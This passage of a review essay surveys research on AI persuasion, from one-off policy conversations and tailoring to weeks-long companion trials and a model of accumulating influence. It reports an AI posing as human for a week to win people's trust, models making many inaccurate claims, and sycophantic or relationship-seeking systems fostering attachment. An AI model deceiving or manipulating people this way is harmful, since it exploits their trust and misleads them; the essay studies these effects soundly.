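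Some participants suspected the AI during the week, but nearly all of them decided it was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which is plausible, although some participants may have had more doubts than they admitted.

The experiment shows that an AI system can maintain a false identity for a week and get people to like it. It doesn't show how much the week of contact added to the persuasion, because nobody received the same request after a single conversation. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings, and study volunteers may be unusually willing to do what they are asked.

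### What extra time adds

The best evidence that influence builds up over time comes from students' grades. *Heterogeneous peer effects of college roommates on academic performance* tracked 5,272 undergraduates who were assigned rooms almost at random and kept the same roommates until graduation. Roommates' grades were more alike than chance would predict, and generally grew more similar the longer they lived together. But roommates' study habits affect each other constantly, whereas they can live together for years and hardly mention politics.

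Closeness may matter as well as time. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* describes an earlier study in which binge drinking spread between assigned roommates, and more so between those who considered themselves best friends. However, the friendships weren't assigned, so some roommates may have become best friends because they both liked drinking.

The most lasting political change appeared in the psychologist Theodore Newcomb's 1930s study of students at Bennington College, a women's college in Vermont, which did not use random assignment. Most of the students came from conservative families and became more liberal during college. Fifty years later, most were still liberal. Those who had returned to their home communities were more likely to have gone back to their earlier politics, while many of the others had moved to more liberal places. The new views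 seem to have lasted partly because many of the women kept living among people who shared them. This resembles Schein's refreezing stage, in which approval from others was supposed to settle a new belief.

In studies where people don't choose their companions, long contact seems to have only a small effect on political views. Seven months with an assigned roommate shifted students' views by perhaps 3 points out of 100, and a ten-minute deep-canvassing conversation can shift views on a single issue by about as much. So the hours friends and partners spend with someone are unlikely to be the only reason they are persuasive.

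Those hours might still help a persuader who used them well. A canvasser spends the whole ten minutes on one subject, while a roommate might spend less than that on it in a year. Fraudsters do use their time to persuade, but they also choose their targets.

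## One conversation with an AI system, and what tailoring adds

Like canvassers, AI systems can keep a whole conversation on one subject, and researchers can randomly assign people to talk to them. These experiments measure how much a stranger can change someone's views in about ten minutes, which gives a baseline for judging what longer contact might add.

### AI against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems.

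In the first three experiments, paid participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a 0–100 scale before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader. The persuader was either a person or an AI system, and nobody told participants which. The median conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

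The AI systems came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had instructions to rely on facts and evidence. They moved people by about 13 percentage points. The researchers tried hard to find humans who could match that, and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best persuaders in most groups.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
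| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

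No individual human persuader did better than the AI systems did on average. The best, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 percentage points. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of 1.0 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance.

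Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies had a much bigger effect. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds and keep to about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 pp, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

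This result fits poorly with the claim that contact time is what limits persuasion. Six replies at 92 seconds each add about nine minutes of waiting, so the slowed conversations were probably at least as long as the normal ones, yet they moved people by 4.2 pp less. How much material people received seems to have mattered more than how long the conversation lasted. This also suggests that more time could help a human persuader cover more material. Although nobody tested this, a debater with a few hours could get through as many facts as the AI did in one conversation, if the other person stayed to listen.

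The fourth experiment measured behaviour by having participants decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. They first talked to either Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI made people somewhat more likely to give, and those who did gave more.

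A donation is harder to dismiss than a rating because the money was real, but it was less than a pound, and the participants had only just received it. Conversations packed with information work well on opinions, but earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found them less effective at getting people to take political action. So an AI system's effect on Ruth's view of the bypass might not predict whether she turns up to a meeting about it.

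### Persuasion by number of claims

The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants who talked to it rated its arguments as weaker and reported learning less. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by only about half as much. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

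An earlier study had pointed to the same explanation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political positions, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 percentage points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to use deep canvassing were less persuasive than those told simply to persuade, perhaps because a model that starts by drawing out someone's views has fewer turns left for arguments.

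On average, each additional claim in that study came with another 0.30 pp of persuasion. The normal AI made 25 more claims than the slowed one, which at that rate would add 7.5 pp. The actual difference was 4.2 pp, so later claims may add less than earlier ones.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was only as persuasive as they were. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must have done something else that worked. Neither study randomly varied the number of claims alone, and an instruction to use more facts also changes the length and tone of a message.

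Many of the claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, an automated check rated 62 percent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain its persuasiveness, since another model told to make things up was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model pushed to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

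Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The DeepMind test of rational persuasion, that the evidence should survive the target's own scrutiny, would therefore be hard to apply here. Participants accepted some claims that a web search would have disproved, but 14 minutes of dense text gave them little chance to look anything up. Contact over weeks would give them more chances to check, so it might weaken this kind of persuasion as well as strengthen it.

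### A conversation or a single message

Responsiveness requires a conversation, so researchers can look for its effect by comparing conversations with messages that people only read. In the 2025 experiments, 200-word messages moved people by 6.1 percentage points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversations with the same models moved people about 50% more, adding 2.9 and 3.6 points respectively.

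Some of that gain probably came from length. Seven exchanges with a chatbot contain far more than 200 words, and therefore more claims, so the comparison varies both how much people read and whether the text responds to them. A fairer test would give the readers an essay as long as the conversation.

Smaller studies have not found this difference between conversations and single messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found effects of 2.5 to 4 pp, and no evidence that interaction did better than one generic message. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no significant difference either, but it compared only seven single-message experiments with five conversational ones. The larger 2025 experiments had enough people to detect a gain of 3 pp, which a small study could easily miss.

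A generic message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. Owen would get much of the effect of an AI system talking to Ruth by writing to her once, at least in an experiment that pays her to read the letter.

### Four kinds of tailoring

Studies of whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive have conflicting results, partly because researchers use "tailoring" to mean different things. Suppose Owen has an AI system write to Ruth. He could tell it her age, job and party, give it her results on a personality test, or pass on her remark that the bypass would cut through the wood where she walks her dog. Or he could tell it nothing about her and rely on it to respond when she brings up the wood in her reply.

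*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in favour of tailoring, which used demographic facts. In the study, 900 Americans debated either a person or GPT-4 in writing for ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81 percent higher odds of moving someone towards its side than a human opponent who didn't have them.

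That 81 percent combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4, though people often quote it as the effect of tailoring alone. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22 percent higher than a human's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives about 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about half. The statistical evidence for that gain is modest (p = 0.04), and it rests on about 150 people in each condition. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

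Other tests of demographic tailoring mostly found little benefit, and Argyle and colleagues found none. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) note in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that tailoring political messages to people's demographics had not made the messages more persuasive, but they caution that they tested only one model and one way of instructing it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals written for the reader's demographic group raised more than generic appeals in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones, so a persuader with inaccurate information about the reader might do better with a generic appeal.

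The debate format may explain why Salvi and colleagues found a benefit from tailoring. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left room for very few arguments, so choosing the right ones mattered more. A model that makes 25 claims is likely to include the one that suits Ruth without knowing anything about her. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the tailored and untailored debates, and they suspect that GPT-4 used the facts to choose which issues to raise. That fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by varying tailoring and length together.

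Personality matching changes how a message sounds or which motives it appeals to. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments, with 1,788 people in total, in which messages ChatGPT had tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than untailored messages. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument that demographics are too crude for tailoring, which needs richer information such as personality or moral values.

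However, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* lists the work of Matz and colleagues among studies in which people perceived tailored content as more persuasive, and a message can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of the system but didn't make it more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that in conversations about charity, changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. If Ruth likes a chatbot more because it sounds like her, she may come back to it more often, which would matter over long contact even if the chatbot's style had no effect on the first day.

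The 2025 experiments tested tailoring to a person's stated reasons as well as to demographics. Before the conversation, participants rated the political position and explained their rating in writing. In the first experiment, some models received the rating and the explanation. In later experiments, the researchers used training data that also contained nine other details, including age, party and how important the issue was to the person. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an untailored effect of 8.5 points. No tailoring method added more than 1 point.

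Other changes made more difference than tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent the person that one. This added 2.3 pp for open models, which anyone can download and modify, and about 0.6 pp for commercial ones. The persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 pp apart, although the versions differed only in post-training, the training a developer adds after a model has learned from a large body of text. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in that first stage of training would add 1.6 pp.

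This is good evidence that giving an AI system a file on someone adds little to a short political conversation. It doesn't show that knowing the person's reasons adds little, because the untailored systems could get those reasons from the conversation. If Ruth types that she is worried about the wood, both systems can respond to that worry, and the file only gives one of them the information a minute earlier. Choosing among a dozen replies also tailored the message to the person, since the second model based its predictions on the conversation so far. To isolate the effect of knowing someone's reasons, researchers would need a system that couldn't use what people typed.

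### Taking a conversation apart

AI conversations about conspiracy theories rely heavily on what the person has said. In the method that Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced in 2024, participants describe a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explain why. An AI model receives their explanation and argues against it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people that tested which parts of this treatment made it effective, mostly by removing or changing one part at a time.

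| Version | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| AI tries to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| People know in advance that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
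| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and its conversations were about a third as effective. In the second experiment, 23 percent of people who at first thought their theory was probably true thought it was probably false after a standard conversation, compared with 1.5 percent after a conversation about something else.

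Facts seem to matter in elections too. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, describes experiments in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes. David Rand, who also worked on those experiments, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than that of campaign adverts. Similar chatbots moved people by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Costello and colleagues report that these chatbots were far less persuasive when they were stopped from using facts.

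The shorter conversations in *Just the Facts* contained about 18 claims instead of 26 and worked at least as well, but this doesn't rule out a benefit from more claims. If each claim adds 0.30 points, removing eight or nine would reduce the effect by less than 3 points, and this experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7. It could also have missed small effects from the other conditions that made no detectable difference. A friendly tone, for example, might add 2 or 3 points.

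The single message kept an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58 percent to all of it. So the model could produce most of the effect without replying to anyone, provided it already had the person's reasons. The experiment didn't test how much those reasons added, because the AI received them in every version that discussed the theory. The natural comparison would be a message that attacked the same theory but ignored those reasons.

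Tailoring may matter more for conspiracy theories than for tax policy. Most people who oppose a tax do so for one of a few familiar reasons, which a general message can cover. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked may rely on one odd detail, such as how the flag moved, and a general message could easily miss it.

### What remains after weeks and months

Most of a single conversation's effect on policy positions fades. The 2025 experiments included a follow-up after one month, and in September 2026 the researchers recontacted everyone from the later experiments.

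| Conversation | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | Later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on UK policies | About 9 pp | 1 month | About 3 pp | 36% (42% in a second set of conversations) |
| AI systems on UK policies | 12.9 pp | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Human persuaders on the same policies | 7.3 pp | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 pp, not distinguishable from zero | 5% |
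| AI on conspiracy theories, in the 2024 experiments | Large | 2 months | No substantive change | Nearly all |

AI kept a small lead of 1.5 percentage points over human persuaders at the later follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues had not originally planned this survey, and only 2,782 of about 4,000 people answered it, but people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. An effect that lasts this long is unlikely to come only from participants trying to please the researchers.

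The donation effect didn't last. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and could give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

Given these numbers, AI's large initial advantage over a good doorstep conversation looks less impressive, because it may not last. In the immigration experiment, deep canvassing still had an effect of *d* = 0.08 after three to six months. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 2 points, about the same as what remained of AI's 12.9-point effect. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in country, topic and delay.

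It isn't clear why the reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted. One possibility is that people treat them as questions of fact, and a good explanation of why the flag moved is still a good explanation two months later. Political opinions also depend on news, friends and party loyalty, which continue to influence people after the conversation ends. But no experiment has followed up both kinds of conversation.

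### Limits of short, paid experiments

Participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2025 experiments they could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, and they averaged seven, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. But Hackenburg and colleagues think it is unclear whether people would choose long, demanding political discussions with AI in their own time. A chatbot that people already use every day might not have this problem, though most of its conversations would be about things other than politics, such as recipes and spreadsheets.

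None of the experiments randomly varied how long people talked, so they can't show whether ten hours of conversation would persuade more than ten minutes. People in the 2026 policy experiments averaged about four conversations each. But within each experiment they discussed a different issue every time and might get a different persuader, so these repeated conversations didn't give one persuader a chance to learn what works on a particular person.

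The same problem limits the evidence on tailoring. The systems had a questionnaire and a paragraph of explanation, much less than a spouse knows or a chatbot could collect over a year. They didn't know which arguments the person had rejected last month, whom the person trusted, or when the person was likely to be tired. Researchers have begun to study personalised models over a longer period, as in *Tailored to you* (2026).

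Participants also had no history with the persuaders. Months of useful advice could make someone trust a chatbot more, and trust seems to make persuasion more effective. Across three of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with an additional 2.1-point fall in belief. If long use raised Ruth's trust by two points, the same argument might move her by about 4 points more. But people who already trust AI may differ in many other ways, and nobody has shown that raising a person's trust would have this effect.

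Finally, the follow-up surveys measured how much of the effect remained after the conversation ended. They can show how quickly Ruth would move back toward her earlier view after one conversation, but not what she would believe if the same system talked to her every week.

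## Repeated contact with AI systems over days and months

If the same AI system talked to Ruth about the bypass every week, its effect on her might grow, level off or weaken. Several research groups have run trials in which people return to the same system for days or weeks, but most measured how people felt about the system rather than whether it changed their opinions. Those feelings still matter because people must trust the system and keep coming back for repeated access to make up for fading, as Barnes suggests it can.

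These trials involve only a few hours of contact, even though they run for many days. In one of the longest, people talked to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, a total of 1.7 to 3.3 hours, which is about as long as Owen would spend with Ruth at a single dinner.

### Closeness and trust

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot kept no memory of the previous days' conversations. For a second group, it received a summary of those conversations. For a third, it received a profile of the person, which another AI model had written from a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events.

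People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by. They also came to see it as more competent and said they were more willing to take its advice.

| Outcome | Average rise per session (*d*) | Status of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19 | Planned |
| How deep and intimate the conversation felt | 0.12 | Planned |
| Perceived competence | 0.15 | Exploratory |
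| Personal details shared | 0.13 | Exploratory |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.12 | Exploratory |
| Advice uptake | 0.08 | Exploratory |

The exploratory results are less certain because the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests they ran, so some may be due to chance. The *d* values also look larger than they would in most of the studies described so far. The researchers divided each change by the variation left after accounting for stable differences between people, which is usually smaller than the full spread of answers. In raw terms, closeness rose by 0.15 points a session, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, and averaged about 4.2.

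The rise can't come from dissatisfied people dropping out, as in Owen's discussion group, because the analysis includes only people who finished all five days. But the study had no group without a chatbot and didn't randomize the number of sessions, so some of the rise could come from participants getting used to the daily routine or the questions. The chatbot also wasn't promoting any particular belief, so while the results suggest that a persuader might be in a better position by Friday than on Monday, they don't show that anyone was persuaded.

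A much smaller study had a similar result. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional-support companion for two weeks. Participants averaged about four sessions a day each, 1,093 in total, and rated the companion's guidance as more helpful over time even though their own messages got shorter. The study had no comparison group.

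Five days may be too short to see people get bored. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults through the four weeks of weekday conversations mentioned above. They tested what happens when an AI system behaves as though it wants a relationship with its user, for example by joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have had experiences of its own. They built five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly, using a steering vector, which is an adjustment to the model's internal calculations whose strength can be varied.

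In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 percentage points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness. The typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unadjusted model to that level.

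Attachment followed a different course from enjoyment. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, and these ratings rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points a week. Most of the increase came in the last week, so it may reflect the approaching loss of daily access more than a steady build-up. Still, over the month, the relationship-seeking versions produced sadness ratings about 6 percentage points higher than the cold ones did. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one.

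Whether people want to come back may matter more to a persuader than whether they enjoy the conversation. People would soon stop answering the door to a canvasser they enjoyed less each week. If an AI system can become less enjoyable and still keep its users, it gets more chances to persuade them. But the participants were paid to return, so the trial couldn't measure how many would have kept talking to it otherwise.

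The longer trials had conflicting results on whether people feel better understood as time passes. In the four-week trial, this feeling fell by 1.7 percentage points a week. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a small rise. In the longest of its studies, which had 1,364 participants, some people had no AI system and the others had 12 conversations with one about personal dilemmas over three weeks. Depending on the group, the system was sycophantic (it affirmed whatever the person thought), neutral or challenging. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral versions, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one.

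The two trials used different models and slightly different questions. Half of the people in the four-week trial discussed British politics, where being understood may matter less than in a conversation about whether to end a friendship. Any of these differences could explain why the results conflict, so it is too early to assume that closeness keeps growing with contact.

### What memory adds

*Tailored to you* found no clear evidence that personalising a chatbot made users feel closer to it. Average closeness over five days was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile, and chance could easily produce differences that small. Closeness also rose at about the same speed in each group, even though participants noticed the personalisation and rated both personalised chatbots as considerably more tailored to them (*d* = 0.67 and 0.79).

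Kirk and colleagues also gave half of their participants a system that remembered earlier conversations. On a 0–100 scale of how much the system seemed to remember them, these participants scored it 83.6, and the others scored theirs 33.0. Memory made no detectable difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the system, but it did shift their ratings about 3 points away from "tool" and towards "friend".

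One reason may be that things other than memory also make people feel known. Even without memory, the relationship-seeking versions scored 13 points higher than the cold ones for seeming to remember the user. Ibrahim and colleagues wiped their system's memory after every conversation, so users' growing sense of being understood in that trial can't have come from the system learning anything about them.

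Personalisation may have put people off at first. After the first session of the DeepMind study, advice uptake was lower with memory (*d* = −0.35) and with the survey profile (*d* = −0.41) than without personalisation. The survey group's gap then narrowed, but at the estimated rates about half of it would remain on the fifth day. The researchers suggest that a chatbot can seem intrusive when it already appears to know someone.

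That explanation doesn't fit the memory group very well, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But it had the same personalisation instructions as the survey group's chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that having these instructions might explain the result. The test was also exploratory, so I would treat the result as a warning about clumsy personalisation rather than as evidence that people resist advice from a system that knows them.

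Memory may have had more effect on what people revealed. Participants in all groups disclosed more personal details over time, but the number rose faster in the memory group, even though its members didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. They were also more willing to accept plausible suggestions from the AI in a task at the end of the week (*d* = 0.17), though no more willing to accept impossible ones. Both results are exploratory. If they hold up, memory could help a system collect information about a person without them noticing a change.

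Having that information doesn't necessarily make the system more persuasive. In single conversations about politics, giving an AI system extra information about someone added less than half a percentage point to its persuasive effect on average. Information that people volunteer over months could be much more useful than questionnaire answers, but a five-day study can't collect much of it. Stored information can also backfire. Some participants in Quan and colleagues' study complained that the companion forgot corrections or repeated advice that no longer suited them.

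### Beliefs that changed without a campaign

Some beliefs did shift in these trials, even though nobody set out to argue for them. After a month, people who used relationship-seeking versions were 4.9 percentage points more inclined than users of the cold versions to think that AI systems are actually conscious. Most still thought they weren't. In a separate trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which 1,506 people had a single session with the AI, the difference was 0.9 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

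This looks like a belief that takes repeated contact to change, and Kirk and colleagues interpret it that way. However, they didn't assign people at random to the short or long trial. Also, people in the long trial answered the question straight after their last conversation, whereas people in the single-session trial answered it about a month after theirs. If a single conversation moved the belief by a few points and most of that shift faded within a month, the results would look the same. To rule this out, researchers would need to question both groups at the same interval after their last conversation.

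Their comparison of goodbyes avoids the timing problem, because participants in both trials made the choice in the same session as a conversation. At the end, they could choose to say goodbye to the AI, which took time and earned them nothing extra. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. People who volunteer for a month of conversations may already be more sociable towards AI, but the two trials recruited from the same pool, so repeated contact probably explains at least part of the difference.

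After five days, the DeepMind participants found it more acceptable to seek friendship or care from a chatbot, and the largest shift, of 0.74 points, was towards sharing intimate information with one. They were also more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the conversations. Any influence may have been unintended, like that of Owen's daily grumbling about traffic.

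Sycophantic AI seems to have made people slightly less satisfied with their social interactions. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to rate this satisfaction at the end of each week. The average was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic version and 5.70 with the neutral one, a gap of about 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The measure was exploratory. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so the difference was in how they judged those interactions.

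The sycophantic version also narrowed the gap with friends and family as a source of advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral version. Because the neutral group had just as many conversations, both comparisons isolate the effect of being agreed with and don't measure the effect of talking to AI for three weeks. The group with no AI could have helped measure that second effect, but it completed only the first and last surveys, so it has no weekly answers to compare.

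The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and then stayed roughly the same for three weeks. In the four-week trial, relationship-seeking AI made people see the system as more of a friend, but this effect was also present by the first weekly survey and didn't grow reliably afterwards. If influence simply added up with contact, both effects should have been larger at the end than after the first week. Instead, these people seem to have formed an impression quickly and kept it.

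In 2025, Fang and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT ran another four-week randomised trial of extended chatbot use. It also studied psychological and social effects rather than persuasion towards a chosen belief. Trials that recruit from the general population are also poorly suited to detecting rare clinical harm, such as delusions in heavy users.

### Repeated debates

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is the project that comes closest to repeated persuasion. In it, 770 Italian adults each debated one of four AI models once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model and the same topic throughout, either climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation. Every debate lasted ten turns. The software secretly added instructions to the participants' messages, telling the model to point out fallacies, keep to about 100 words and never let the person change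 the subject.

The models had no fixed position to defend, which limits what the study can show about sustained access. They criticised whatever the participant argued, so if Ruth said that climate policy was too strict and Owen said that it was too lax, the same model could push them in opposite directions. Averaging the participants' answers wouldn't show whether four debates can lead people to a belief that someone else has chosen.

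The study's measures are also hard to interpret. After each debate, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The second rating doesn't show which way the opinion moved, and people may misjudge how much their own views have changed. In one sample record, a participant rated their conviction in their initial arguments at 100 out of 100 and the change in their opinion at 50. They may have come to hold the same view for better reasons, or they may not have been reading carefully.

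The study also had no group that skipped the debates. If people became less sure of their views about climate change over the four weeks, the cause might be the debates, the news or answering the same question repeatedly. Only 29 percent of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset, and those who stayed for four compulsory debates with an AI model may be unusually patient or open to other views. Carrillo and colleagues published the conversations and ratings for others to study, but their paper doesn't report how opinions changed. Researchers could still use the data to compare the four models, since the study assigned each person a model at random.

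Kirk and colleagues also collected data on persuasion during their month-long trial. Participants in the political half chose from 25 policy topics and rated their support before and after the AI argued in favour. Once a week, everyone also discussed a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The donation task is especially relevant here because it repeats persuasion towards one kind of action each week. Kirk and colleagues left the results of these tasks to a separate paper.

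None of these trials reports what happens when a system argues for one belief repeatedly. The week-long romance-baiting experiment ended with a request, but it had no one-day comparison. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, published in late 2025, called for longitudinal studies in real-world settings for much the same reason.

### A simple model of accumulation

Without such a trial, we can still calculate the effect of repeated conversations under different assumptions. Suppose an AI system talks to Ruth about the bypass once a month. Each conversation raises her support by *e* percentage points, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect lasts until the next month.

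After the first conversation, the effect is *e*. A month later *re* remains, and the second conversation brings it to *e* + *re*. The third brings it to *e* + *re* + *r*²*e*. After *n* conversations, the total is

*e*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is less than 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *e*/(1 − *r*). At that limit, Ruth loses as much between conversations as she gains from each one.

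For *e*, the table uses the 12.9 pp average from AI conversations about UK policies. The two candidates for *r* are about 0.40 and 0.82. The first comes from the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where about 40 percent of the effect remained after one month. The second comes from the later ones, where 14 percent remained after five to ten months. It assumes that ten months had passed and that the effect faded at a constant rate (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14).

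| Conversations, one a month | Effect if *r* = 0.40 | Effect if *r* = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 pp | 12.9 pp |
| 2 | 18.1 pp | 23.5 pp |
| 3 | 20.1 pp | 32.2 pp |
| 6 | 21.4 pp | 49.9 pp |
| 12 | 21.5 pp | 65.0 pp |
| Limit | 21.5 pp | About 72 pp |
| Three months after stopping at the limit | 1.4 pp | About 40 pp |

With the lower retention, nearly all of the gain comes from the first three conversations, and a year of contact adds little beyond what three months would achieve. Ruth's support would also fall from 21.5 percentage points above its starting point just after a conversation to 8.6 just before the next. If the system stopped talking to her, she would almost return to her original view within three months. With the higher retention, the system could turn a firm opponent into a supporter, and much of the change would remain after the contact ended.

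The two columns start from the same conversation and differ only in how quickly its effect fades. How long the effect lasts therefore matters at least as much as its initial size, although researchers report the initial size far more often.

### Two retention figures, two decay curves

A constant rate of decay can't fit both follow-ups. If 40 percent of the effect survived each month, about 1 percent would be left after five months, or 0.13 of the original 12.9 percentage points, but the researchers found 1.9. If 82 percent survived each month, the effect after the first month would be about twice what they found.

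The figures would be consistent if the effect fades quickly at first and slowly later. If 55 percent of it disappears within the first month, and the other 45 percent shrinks by 11 percent every month from the start, about 40 percent would be left after one month and 14 percent after ten, as in the two follow-ups. For example, people might soon forget most of what the system told them, while a few of its points change how they think about the issue.

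The limit for a curve like this can still be calculated by adding up what remains from every earlier conversation, and it is about 60 percentage points. Nearly all of the build-up comes from the part of the effect that fades slowly, because the part that vanishes within a month never accumulates. A follow-up after one month captures the steepest part of the decline, so it can make repeated persuasion look much weaker than it would be.

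The estimate also depends heavily on when the later follow-up took place. If I assume five months instead of ten, the constant-rate version has an *r* of about 0.67 and a limit of about 40 percentage points, and the two-part version has a limit of about 35 percentage points. Since participants' gaps varied between five and ten months, the model is compatible with any values between the five-month and ten-month estimates.

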